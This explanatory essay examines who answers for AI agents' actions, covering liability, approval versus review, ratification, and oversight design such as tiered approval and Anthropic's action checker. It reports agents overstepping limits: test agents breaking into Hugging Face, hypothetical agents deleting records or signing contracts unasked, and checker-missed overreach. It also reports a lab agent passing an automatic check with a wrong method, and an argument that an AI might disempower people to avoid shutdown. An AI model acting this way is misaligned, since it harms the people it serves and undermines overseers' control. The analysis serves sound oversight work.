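California and New York require the leading developers to have safety protocols and disclose them. Liability in both states still depends mostly on negligence, and American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product.

One current case involves an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Ramakrishnan had warned that product liability, unlike negligence, would not cover harm from models that escape during testing. European rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic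 over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

### Deterring the AI itself

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They worry that if an AI has lasting goals that differ from people's, people have reason to shut it down and it has reason to disempower them first, so each side may do best by striking early. If the two could trade reliably over a long time, each would have something to lose by attacking. Damages could then deter the AI as they deter a firm, by taking money it could use to pursue its goals.

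Fining an AI could work only if the AI wants things that money can buy, expects to be caught, and cares about what happens after the penalty. An agent that exists only to move a clinic's database has no later plans for a fine to disrupt. If a developer runs thousands of copies of one model, a court would also have to decide which of them should pay. Trade restrains an AI only while it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants, so this protection is weakest against the most powerful systems.

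AI systems with their own money could also make the judgment-proof problem worse. If a developer could pass its liability to an agent that has $1,000, victims would recover at most $1,000 and the developer would have little reason to make the next agent safer. Any liability placed on an AI would have to add to the developer's liability, not replace it. Developers can already penalize an agent's behavior in training without giving it property, but they need a reason to spend money on it.

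## Who answers when an approved plan goes wrong

If the clinic's agent deletes records that nobody can recover, a court may make the developer pay. Even then, the patients will probably want to know why the agent could delete the only other copy, who agreed to that, and what that person knew at the time.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum doesn't have to impose consequences, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

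Bovens treats accountability as retrospective. Orders and permissions are forms of control but don't in themselves make anyone explain what they have done. At the clinic, advance approval controls the agent, but it also gives the manager a decision to account for later. She may question the developer and also face questions from the clinic's owners.

### What an AI agent can contribute

An agent's software can log every command, and the agent can answer questions about the log at any hour. Its explanations are less reliable than the log. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that an agent's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a person who misleads an inquiry risks losing their job or reputation.

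*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 conference, argues that an AI agent has nothing comparable at risk and can't feel deterrence. Nobody has established that any penalty matters to an AI system. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. For now, people and organizations have to bear the consequences.

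### Correction and punishment

After a failure, the developer can retrain the model, and the clinic can restrict it or stop using it. These corrections need only a reason to expect that the behavior will cause more trouble. They may resemble disciplining an employee, but they differ from punishment, which is a response to a wrong and is fair only if the wrongdoer deserves it.

Suppose the same model works at 500 clinics and deletes the wrong database at one of them. The developer should correct all 500 copies, although 499 have done nothing wrong. If the records were instead lost through a fault in other software that nobody could have known about, retraining the model would not help and might teach it to avoid sound decisions.

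Correction changes the model directly, so it works whether or not the model cares about it. But it affects only future cases, and a developer that announces a retrained model still hasn't explained why it released the old one.

### What approval does to responsibility

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that one person's responsibility for a harm doesn't reduce anyone else's, so two people can each be fully responsible for it. On this view, a manager who signs a plan becomes answerable for it, and everyone else who was responsible, including the developer, remains so.

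How far her approval excuses anyone else should depend on what she knew. American law has a similar rule for agents, people who act on behalf of others. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal's consent excuses conduct that would normally breach the agent's duty of loyalty only if the agent has disclosed all the material facts, including those the agent should have known. By the same reasoning, her signature on a vague plan gives a developer little protection.

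| What happened | At the clinic | Who should answer, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed the plan, and it failed | Staff compared the databases, but an unknown fault in the new software later destroyed records | The manager, for her reasons for approving. Good reasons clear her of blame. |
| The agent departed from the plan | It deleted a database on another server | The developer, for the departure. The clinic, for giving the agent access to that server. |
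| The approver could not have understood the risk | The plan relied on a technical setting whose danger only the developer knew | The developer, for leaving out the danger. The clinic's owners, if they chose an approver who had no way to judge such plans. |
| Nobody approved the act, and the result was good | The agent changed the billing rules by itself, and insurers refused fewer claims | The developer and the clinic, for an agent that could act without permission |

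The agent's departure from the plan matters when the clinic and the developer argue over who should pay, but it is a much weaker excuse to offer patients. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that principals who want to escape liability typically claim that the agent was never theirs or that it exceeded its authority. Air Canada similarly suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* defends this approach, arguing that businesses choose to deploy chatbots and can monitor them, while customers can't tell which promises the business has authorized.

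A good result can also hide a bad method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to average the speed of each fruit fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the scientists found the error only by reviewing the agent's steps. The clinic may miss a similar error if it accepts its better billing figures without reviewing the agent's steps. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that repeatedly letting an agent do a kind of task may give it implied authority to continue, so the clinic may also be giving permission for next time.

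### Accepting an act afterward

In agency law, a principal can accept an unauthorized act after the fact through *ratification*, and the act then binds her as if she had authorized it at the time. DeMott (2009) explains in *Ratification* that she must know all the material facts. She also usually can't hold the other party to the parts she likes while rejecting the rest.

Suppose the clinic's agent signs a three-year contract for claims-checking software without asking. If the manager reads the terms and tells the supplier that she accepts, the clinic is committed to the contract. She may also ratify it by continuing to use the software once she knows the terms.

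Ratification gives the principal a valuable option. Suppose a clinic's agent signs ten unauthorized contracts, and prices then move so that five are worth $1,000 each to the clinic and five would cost it $1,000 each. Together the contracts are worth nothing, but if the clinic could wait and ratify only the good ones, it would gain $5,000 at the suppliers' expense. United States law limits this by letting a supplier withdraw before the clinic ratifies. In Germany, a supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

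Ratification seems well suited to AI agents that act first and report later, but it depends on the principal knowing what she is accepting. The law professor David Hoffman imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. A settings error makes it accept a clause that protects the suppliers at the company's expense. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual, which may ratify a clause that nobody at the company has read. Checking the transactions at one minute each would take 200 hours.

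It is also unclear whether the doctrine covers software. The Restatement defines an agent as a person, and a federal appeals court has held that companies could not ratify text messages sent by a firm that was not their agent, according to the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*. A court might instead treat the AI as the clinic's own tool, and the contract could then bind the clinic from the start.

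Even if the doctrine applies, refusing to ratify helps only when it can still change the outcome. The manager can disown a contract, but disowning the deletion won't bring back the records. She will also decide after seeing how the act turned out, so she may reward luck. French and Belgian law offer a useful model, because a principal can accept the contract while reserving her claims against the agent. The clinic could likewise keep the software, record the signing as a breach, and take away the agent's power to sign contracts.

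### The responsibility gap

So far, somebody has always been available to answer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, this isn't always so:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
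3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behavior, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
4. The operator often can't supervise the machine either, because it has more information or works too fast.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions to deserve responsibility for them.

Matthias gave the example of an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, causing a costly missed meeting. He thought society couldn't realistically give up such machines, so the gap in responsibility would widen.

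The third premise only partly fits today's AI agents. Developers mostly stop training a model before releasing it, so they can test the version that customers will use, though they still can't predict what it will do in every job. The fourth premise often describes a choice, since the clinic could make the agent wait for an answer or give it less access.

The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion, because people can lack control over a machine's action and still control whether the machine is in a position to take it. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite, but we still blame an owner who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a playground. The clinic can't predict which bill its agent will get wrong, but it can find out roughly how often the agent makes mistakes and decide what to let it do. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't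 rule out errors. But people don't need certainty to be responsible for taking a risk, and Matthias allowed that the manufacturer in his elevator example might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings.

Remy Wehrung makes a similar point in a discussion under *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum. If an agent can read, export and delete data, Wehrung asks why someone gave it all three permissions together.

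Kiener argues that AI leaves too many people responsible for a harm, not too few. On his account, people must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He models this on Bernard Williams's truck driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own but still owes the parents an explanation. When a self-driving car crashes, its engineers, testers and owner may all owe an explanation.

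Kiener's argument fills the gap if responsibility means owing an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish this gap in accountability from a gap in culpability, which Kiener's argument leaves open because sometimes nobody deserves blame, as in ordinary accidents. A bigger worry is that a dozen people could each say they did their best and face no consequences. Patients need at least one party that can face consequences, and the businesses that build and deploy the agent are the obvious candidates because they chose to use it and profit from it.

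### Blame on the nearest human

People may be too quick to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Later accounts also blamed the control room's design and managers who had cut corners on maintenance and ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

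Elish's cases show how blame can settle on an operator, but a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. The operators also made the accident worse. The operator was also partly at fault in her more recent example, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and did not charge Uber. The driver had reportedly been watching a television show, so blaming her was reasonable, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

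Passi and Singh fear that users of AI agents will end up in the same position. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. Companies tend to add pause buttons and confirmation prompts instead, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Their evidence comes largely from scientists testing agents in a laboratory, and many offices will have less expertise and time than those scientists.

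If the clinic's manager has half an hour a day to review 60 requests, she has 30 seconds for each. A bad approval then reflects how the owners organized her work more than how careful she was. She should answer for what she could have noticed and refused. If she knew that she was approving requests blindly, she should also answer for not telling anyone. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand an investigation, and give those people the time and training to do it.

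### Records for later judgment

Nobody can apply these distinctions a year later from memory. The clinic has to collect the evidence while the agent works:

| What a reviewer needs to find out | What the clinic should keep |
|---|---|
| What did the manager approve? | The exact plan she saw, including the predicted results and the risks it listed |
| Could she have judged it? | What other evidence she had, what she asked, how long she had, and whether she could refuse |
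| Why could the agent do this at all? | Its permissions, who granted them, and why |
| What did the agent do? | Every action and every departure from the plan, with the version of the model and its instructions |
| What happened next? | Dated results, including complaints and near misses |

The agent's reasons are more useful if it writes them down before acting. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want agents to give users an account before acting and explain their behavior afterward. A reviewer could then compare the two accounts with each other and with the log.

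The clinic also has to show that nobody has altered the log. Henri Sirkkavaara, who develops an open-source tool for overseeing agents, recommends in *Article 14 at runtime* that software compute a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code, so that changing one entry changes every code from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the clinic should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its insurer, every day. Even then, the codes can't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them.

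A complete log can be too long to use. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities, among those where presidents were born, that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long. Software that linked each part of a result to the steps behind it would help reviewers find what they need.

The developer may hold much of this material, and it has little reason to hand it over after an accident. Before using the agent, the clinic should therefore sign a contract that guarantees it access to the logs. It should also keep its own copy of them for as long as someone could still discover that a patient record is missing.

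## Which decisions suit advance approval and which suit review

A clinic can't keep such full records of everything its agent does, or have a person check it all, so it has to choose which decisions the manager sees beforehand, which she judges later and which she leaves alone. Organizations faced this choice long before AI, because managers can't watch everything their staff do or measure all the results.

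### What managers can observe

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) sorted government agencies into four types by whether managers can observe what staff do each day and whether they can observe the results. *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship* (Tavich, 2017) used these types to sort the work of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, and the types also fit AI tasks.

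| Type of work | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the results? | At the ministry | A similar AI task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people | Copying the patient records |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Advising ministers on policy | Writing leaflets that urge patients to stop smoking |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work | Arguing with insurers by phone over hundreds of refused claims |
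| Coping | No | No | Protecting children at risk | Supporting patients with depression in private chats |

The clinic's manager can read the leaflet before it goes out, but she will never know who gave up smoking because of it, so she has to judge it by its content and may as well do that in advance. She has no time to listen to hundreds of phone calls, but she can see how much the insurers pay, so she has to judge the calls by their results.

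Work can change type. Wilson classed an army as procedural in peacetime, when generals can watch soldiers train but can't tell whether the training would win a war. In wartime it becomes craft, because they can see who is winning but can't see much of what their units do. Wilson also urged caution in using the four types, and Tavich found one reason for it. Paying income support is mostly production, but it includes preventing fraud, which takes judgment that managers can't easily observe. The clinic's database move is similarly mixed, so it makes more sense to classify each step than the job as a whole.

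### Judging the steps or the output

An agent's log shows nearly all of its work, which seems to turn craft, where managers can observe only results, into production, where they can also observe the work. But a manager can see an action without knowing whether it was a good one. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asked whether managers know which steps lead to the output they want, and whether they can measure that output.

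In a tin-can plant, managers know the steps perfectly, so if the workers and machines follow them, the cans will be good even if nobody inspects them. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profits and markdowns. The Apollo program could have relied on either checking the steps or judging the result, because its engineers knew every step and could easily tell whether the capsule had come back. Since a single failure would have been so serious, hundreds of ground controllers watched each step.

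The clinic's manager should check the steps of the deletion before it runs, because a program that compares the databases afterward would find any mistake too late. She can judge the checkup reminders by their results, since a count of which patients come back is probably a better guide than her opinion of the wording.

Managers don't always choose a method because it suits the work. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of a hierarchy and found that managers measure output when they need to show legitimate evidence of performance, and watch behavior when they understand how the work produces its results. The clinic's owners may therefore ask for a monthly error rate because it looks good in a report, even for work the manager could judge better by reading it.

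### When neither the steps nor the output will do

Ouchi's example of the hardest case is a company's research laboratory. Nobody can write down the steps that lead to a discovery, and it may take 10 to 50 years for anyone to fully appreciate one. Rewarding scientists for quick results would encourage the wrong results. Laboratories instead recruit a few people whose long training has taught them what good research is, and keep reminding them of it through seminars, conferences and publications. Hospitals also rely on this method, since they can seldom trace a patient's recovery to one nurse.

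AI developers try something similar when they train a model to have good values, but it is harder to check whether they succeeded. Ouchi noted that people learn values slowly, so this kind of control needs a stable group. A doctor's colleagues see her work for years in situations that nobody staged, whereas the clinic may get a new model every few months and know it mainly through its developer's tests.

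The chatbot for patients with depression falls into this cell. Most conversations stay private, a nurse who reads one may not know whether the chatbot replied well, and a patient's recovery depends on much else. But many clinics can use the same chatbot, so researchers could offer it to a random half of 10,000 patients and compare the two halves after six months. They could then measure an effect that no clinic could see in a single patient, which would move the chatbot from the coping cell to the craft cell.

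Until someone runs such a trial, the clinic would do better to give the chatbot work that people can check, such as reminding patients of appointments and passing alarming messages to a nurse. This caution leaves some patients with only a place on a waiting list, which is a good reason to run the trial soon.

### Weak penalties and costly checks

Review can also work through the threat of a penalty. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies cases where the penalty is too small. In its model, several candidates compete for a prize, and each states how much good they would do with it. The judge learns the truth only after awarding the prize, and can then take back only part of it.

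Suppose many developers want the clinic's billing contract, and each states how much its agent will cut refused claims. The clinic picks the highest figure. If that figure turns out to be false, the clinic cancels the contract, but by then the developer has earned 60% of its profit. A weak developer has almost no chance of winning if it tells the truth, so it exaggerates for some chance of keeping that 60%. Better developers then have to exaggerate too. In the end everyone states the maximum, and the clinic is choosing at random despite the threat of cancellation.

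To keep weak developers honest, the clinic has to give them at least 60% of the chance of being chosen that strong ones have. With many candidates, the best rule is to set a bar, shortlist everyone who claims to be above it and about 60% of the rest at random, then pick the winner at random from the shortlist. If half of the developers are strong, this raises the chance of picking a strong one from 50% to about 63%. A penalty that took back 90% of the profit would raise it to about 91%. With few candidates, the clinic should still choose the highest claim, but it should cap claims at both ends so that developers gain little by exaggerating.

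Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk add that if the judge could take back the whole prize but had to pay for checking, their model would be equivalent to an earlier one in which the check comes before the award. So the timing of a check matters less for honesty than how much of the prize the judge can take back. The model overstates how well review works, because it assumes that the judge always learns the truth. It also describes developers better than AI agents, because it assumes that the candidate wants the prize.

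Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied checks made before money is spent. In their model, the spender knows more than the principal about what is needed, but always wants to spend somewhat more than the principal would. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals the true need. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a spending limit with an escape clause. The spender chooses freely below the limit, but one who needs much more can ask for an audit and then gets the amount the principal would have chosen.

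Auditing everyone is never best in this model, however little an audit costs. A low limit already keeps people with small needs close to the right amount, and they can't pretend to have large needs because anyone who claims large needs is audited. Companies use such rules for their divisions' budgets, and sales staff can often give discounts up to a certain percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones.

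If audits cost more, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests. The spender may then take one very large amount without an audit. That amount is set so high that someone with a moderate need would rather be audited than overspend by that much. This works only if the principal can commit to an arrangement that she will later want to change. If she can't, and audits are worthwhile at all, the limit with an escape clause is again best.

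This suits overeager agents, which tend to do somewhat more than their users want. The clinic could let its agent spend up to $500 on software without asking. But the model covers only a single decision with a perfect audit. An agent that needs a $3,000 program might buy six $500 modules, so the clinic would need a monthly spending limit as well. The manager will also sometimes approve a purchase she should have refused.

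### Five tests for a decision

| Decision | Can people undo it? | How soon do results come? | Can a person read the plan? | Can a person read the result? | How many are there? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program's code | Yes, until it goes live | Minutes for tests, weeks for rare faults | Partly | Mostly, by running it | Hundreds a day | Review, with approval before it goes live |
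| Refunding a patient $30 | Hardly worth the trouble | Within days | Yes | Yes | Dozens a day | A limit, and review of a sample |
| Paying a new supplier $40,000 | Seldom, once the money has moved on | Days or weeks | Yes | Yes | A few a month | Approval |
| Telling the public about a data leak | No | Hours | Yes, the draft is most of the act | Partly | Very few | Approval |
| Designing a drug trial | Not for patients already treated | Years | Yes, if the reader is a specialist | Only if the design is sound | Few | Approval, then review at set dates |
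| Changing who can get housing benefit | In part | Months or years | The rule, but not its effects | Only by comparison with the old rule | Few, each affecting thousands | Approval of a trial, then review |

When the tests conflict, the most important one is whether people can undo the decision. If they can undo it easily, they can usually let the agent act, provided somebody notices most of the mistakes in time. If they can't, approval helps only when the approver can follow the plan or find out something useful before answering. Neither method suits a decision that fails both tests, such as an irreversible act based on an argument nobody understands. People should break such decisions into smaller ones or do without them.

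Advance approval is impractical when there are too many decisions, since nobody has time to approve each of the 1,000 codes the agent puts on bills every day.

A code change seems to suit review while it is being tested, because developers keep every earlier version and can go back to it. But if the new code has charged 400 patients twice, going back won't refund them. Approval therefore fits best just before the code starts to affect real patients, after the tests have shown what it does.

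The public message suits advance approval better than review. Reactions arrive within hours and the clinic can publish a correction, but a correction seldom reaches everyone who saw the original, and some of them will have saved a copy. Approval also works unusually well here because the approver sees almost exactly what the public will see, whereas a plan to copy a database only describes the copying. Reading the draft takes a few minutes. For a notice about holiday opening hours, even that may be too much, and an approved template would do.

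The payment request is dangerous because it looks easy to understand. Criminals often send a genuine supplier's invoice with their own bank account on it, and an approver who checks only the name and the amount will miss this. Someone has to compare the account number with a source the agent didn't supply, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the clinic already had.

A drug trial suits advance approval even though nobody knows yet whether the drug works, because the approvers judge whether the patients face reasonable risks and whether the trial can give a clear answer. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, for example, the harm done by the drugs became clear only because the design included a placebo group. A later review can't add a comparison group that the researchers left out. The trial also needed review, and an independent board looked at the results as they came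 in and recommended stopping two of the drugs early.

The change to housing benefit is the hardest case. The government can't tell from the plan whether it will work, but if it adopts the change and waits for results, some families may lose their homes in the first year. The people who will live under the rule also have a claim to be heard before it starts. A trial in randomly chosen towns partly addresses both concerns. But it treats similar families differently for a year, which needs a justification. It can also miss effects that appear only when the rule applies everywhere. Landlords in one trial town may leave rents alone, but if every tenant in the country gets more money, rents may rise. So the government should also set dates for reviewing the rule after adopting it nationally.

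### Combining the two

A *pilot* applies a decision to a few cases before anyone commits to the rest. The manager approves the risk of a small, bearable loss and gets results to judge. The chance that a pilot reveals a fault depends on how common the fault is. If a new billing rule spoils one bill in 50, a pilot of 150 bills has a 95% chance of including a spoiled one. If it spoils one in 1,000, the chance is 14%. Pilots are good at finding common faults, but the clinic still needs some way to undo or limit the harm from rare ones.

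*Setting limits and reviewing the work done within them* saves the manager from approving each act. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, advice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to its customers, sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent does low-risk, reversible things alone, tells an operator about medium-risk ones as it goes ahead, and waits for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. Telling the operator about medium-risk actions makes sense only if the operator can still do something about them. AWS also recommends deciding in advance what happens if the approver doesn't answer, such as asking someone else or falling back to a safe default. For the deletion, the safe default is to keep the database.

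*Sampling* suits decisions that are numerous and individually small. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its billing codes wrong, and each day the manager reads 20 of its 1,000 codes. She has a 33% chance of finding an error on the first day and an 87% chance within a working week. But if the agent makes only one serious error a month, she has a 2% chance of reading it. She can improve her chances by reading every bill above a certain amount and sampling the rest. She should pick the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that it can't take more care over the cases she will see.

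With *approval only at the irreversible step*, the agent copies the records and switches the systems without asking, then stops before it deletes anything. The manager can then look at the results before deciding whether to approve the deletion.

Anthropic's programming agent partly follows this principle when an automated check stands in for the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can then read files freely. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because people can review and undo those edits later. An AI model checks the remaining actions, such as running commands, before they happen. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

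In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the checker, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says that the checker is an improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent act without approval, and arguably a step backward for people who read every request carefully.

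### Medicines and stock trades

Drug regulators combine approval with later surveillance because each finds harms that the other misses. Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before they can sell it. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, trials with 5,000 people have only a 39% chance of including even one case, and doctors might put a single case down to coincidence. Once millions of people have taken the drug, there will be hundreds of cases. The diabetes drug troglitazone came off the American market in 2000, three years after its approval, because of reports of liver failure.

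Reports from doctors work well for harms like troglitazone's, because liver failure is rare and doctors look for an unusual cause when they see it. They work badly when a drug raises the rate of a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a randomized trial showed the extra risk. The clinic has the same difficulty with wrong bills, because patients complained about those before it had an agent, so a new complaint gives little reason to suspect the agent.

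Stock markets handle far more decisions, and much faster. Since 2010, American rules have required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Software does this in a fraction of a second, so it can check only simple things, such as whether an order is far too large or would take the customer over a credit limit.

Advance approval of individual orders would miss most market manipulation. In *spoofing*, a trader places buy orders and plans to cancel them, so that others think demand is high. A single canceled order looks innocent, so investigators look for a pattern across hundreds of orders, and they can still fine the trader months later.

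On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Reviewing the trades afterward could not have prevented the loss, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled the trades in only a handful of stocks. A working limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders after a much smaller loss, without anyone having to know what was wrong with the software.

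An agent's routine actions are too numerous and too fast for a person to approve each one. Software can enforce simple limits that stop the worst of them, and later review can find patterns, such as an agent always choosing the more expensive of two billing codes. Big, irreversible steps suit advance approval because they are rare enough for someone to spend a day on each.

### What experienced users do

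In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions that ran without any manual approval rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way.

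The figures are also consistent with other explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five or more a day and may have differed from other users from the start.

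Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. The data don't show whether they did so in time or how many errors they missed, so they can't establish that watching is as safe as approving.

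The shift may not carry over from software to other work. People can test a program and compare it with the previous version before they release it. Anthropic expects a slower or different change in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Half of all turns also lasted less than about 45 seconds, and these are much easier to supervise than the longest turns, which by January ran past 45 minutes.

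The best evidence for requiring approval only before irreversible actions is Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so an agent following that rule would ask about once in 125 actions. But the model that classified the actions couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering. An agent that emails patients all day would have to ask far more often, or work within limits that someone approved beforehand.

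In the same data, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which is a concern, and Anthropic thinks both figures are overestimates. Long jobs have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so they gain the most from a single approval request before the irreversible step. The person who gets that request may not have looked at the job for an hour and needs time to catch up before answering.
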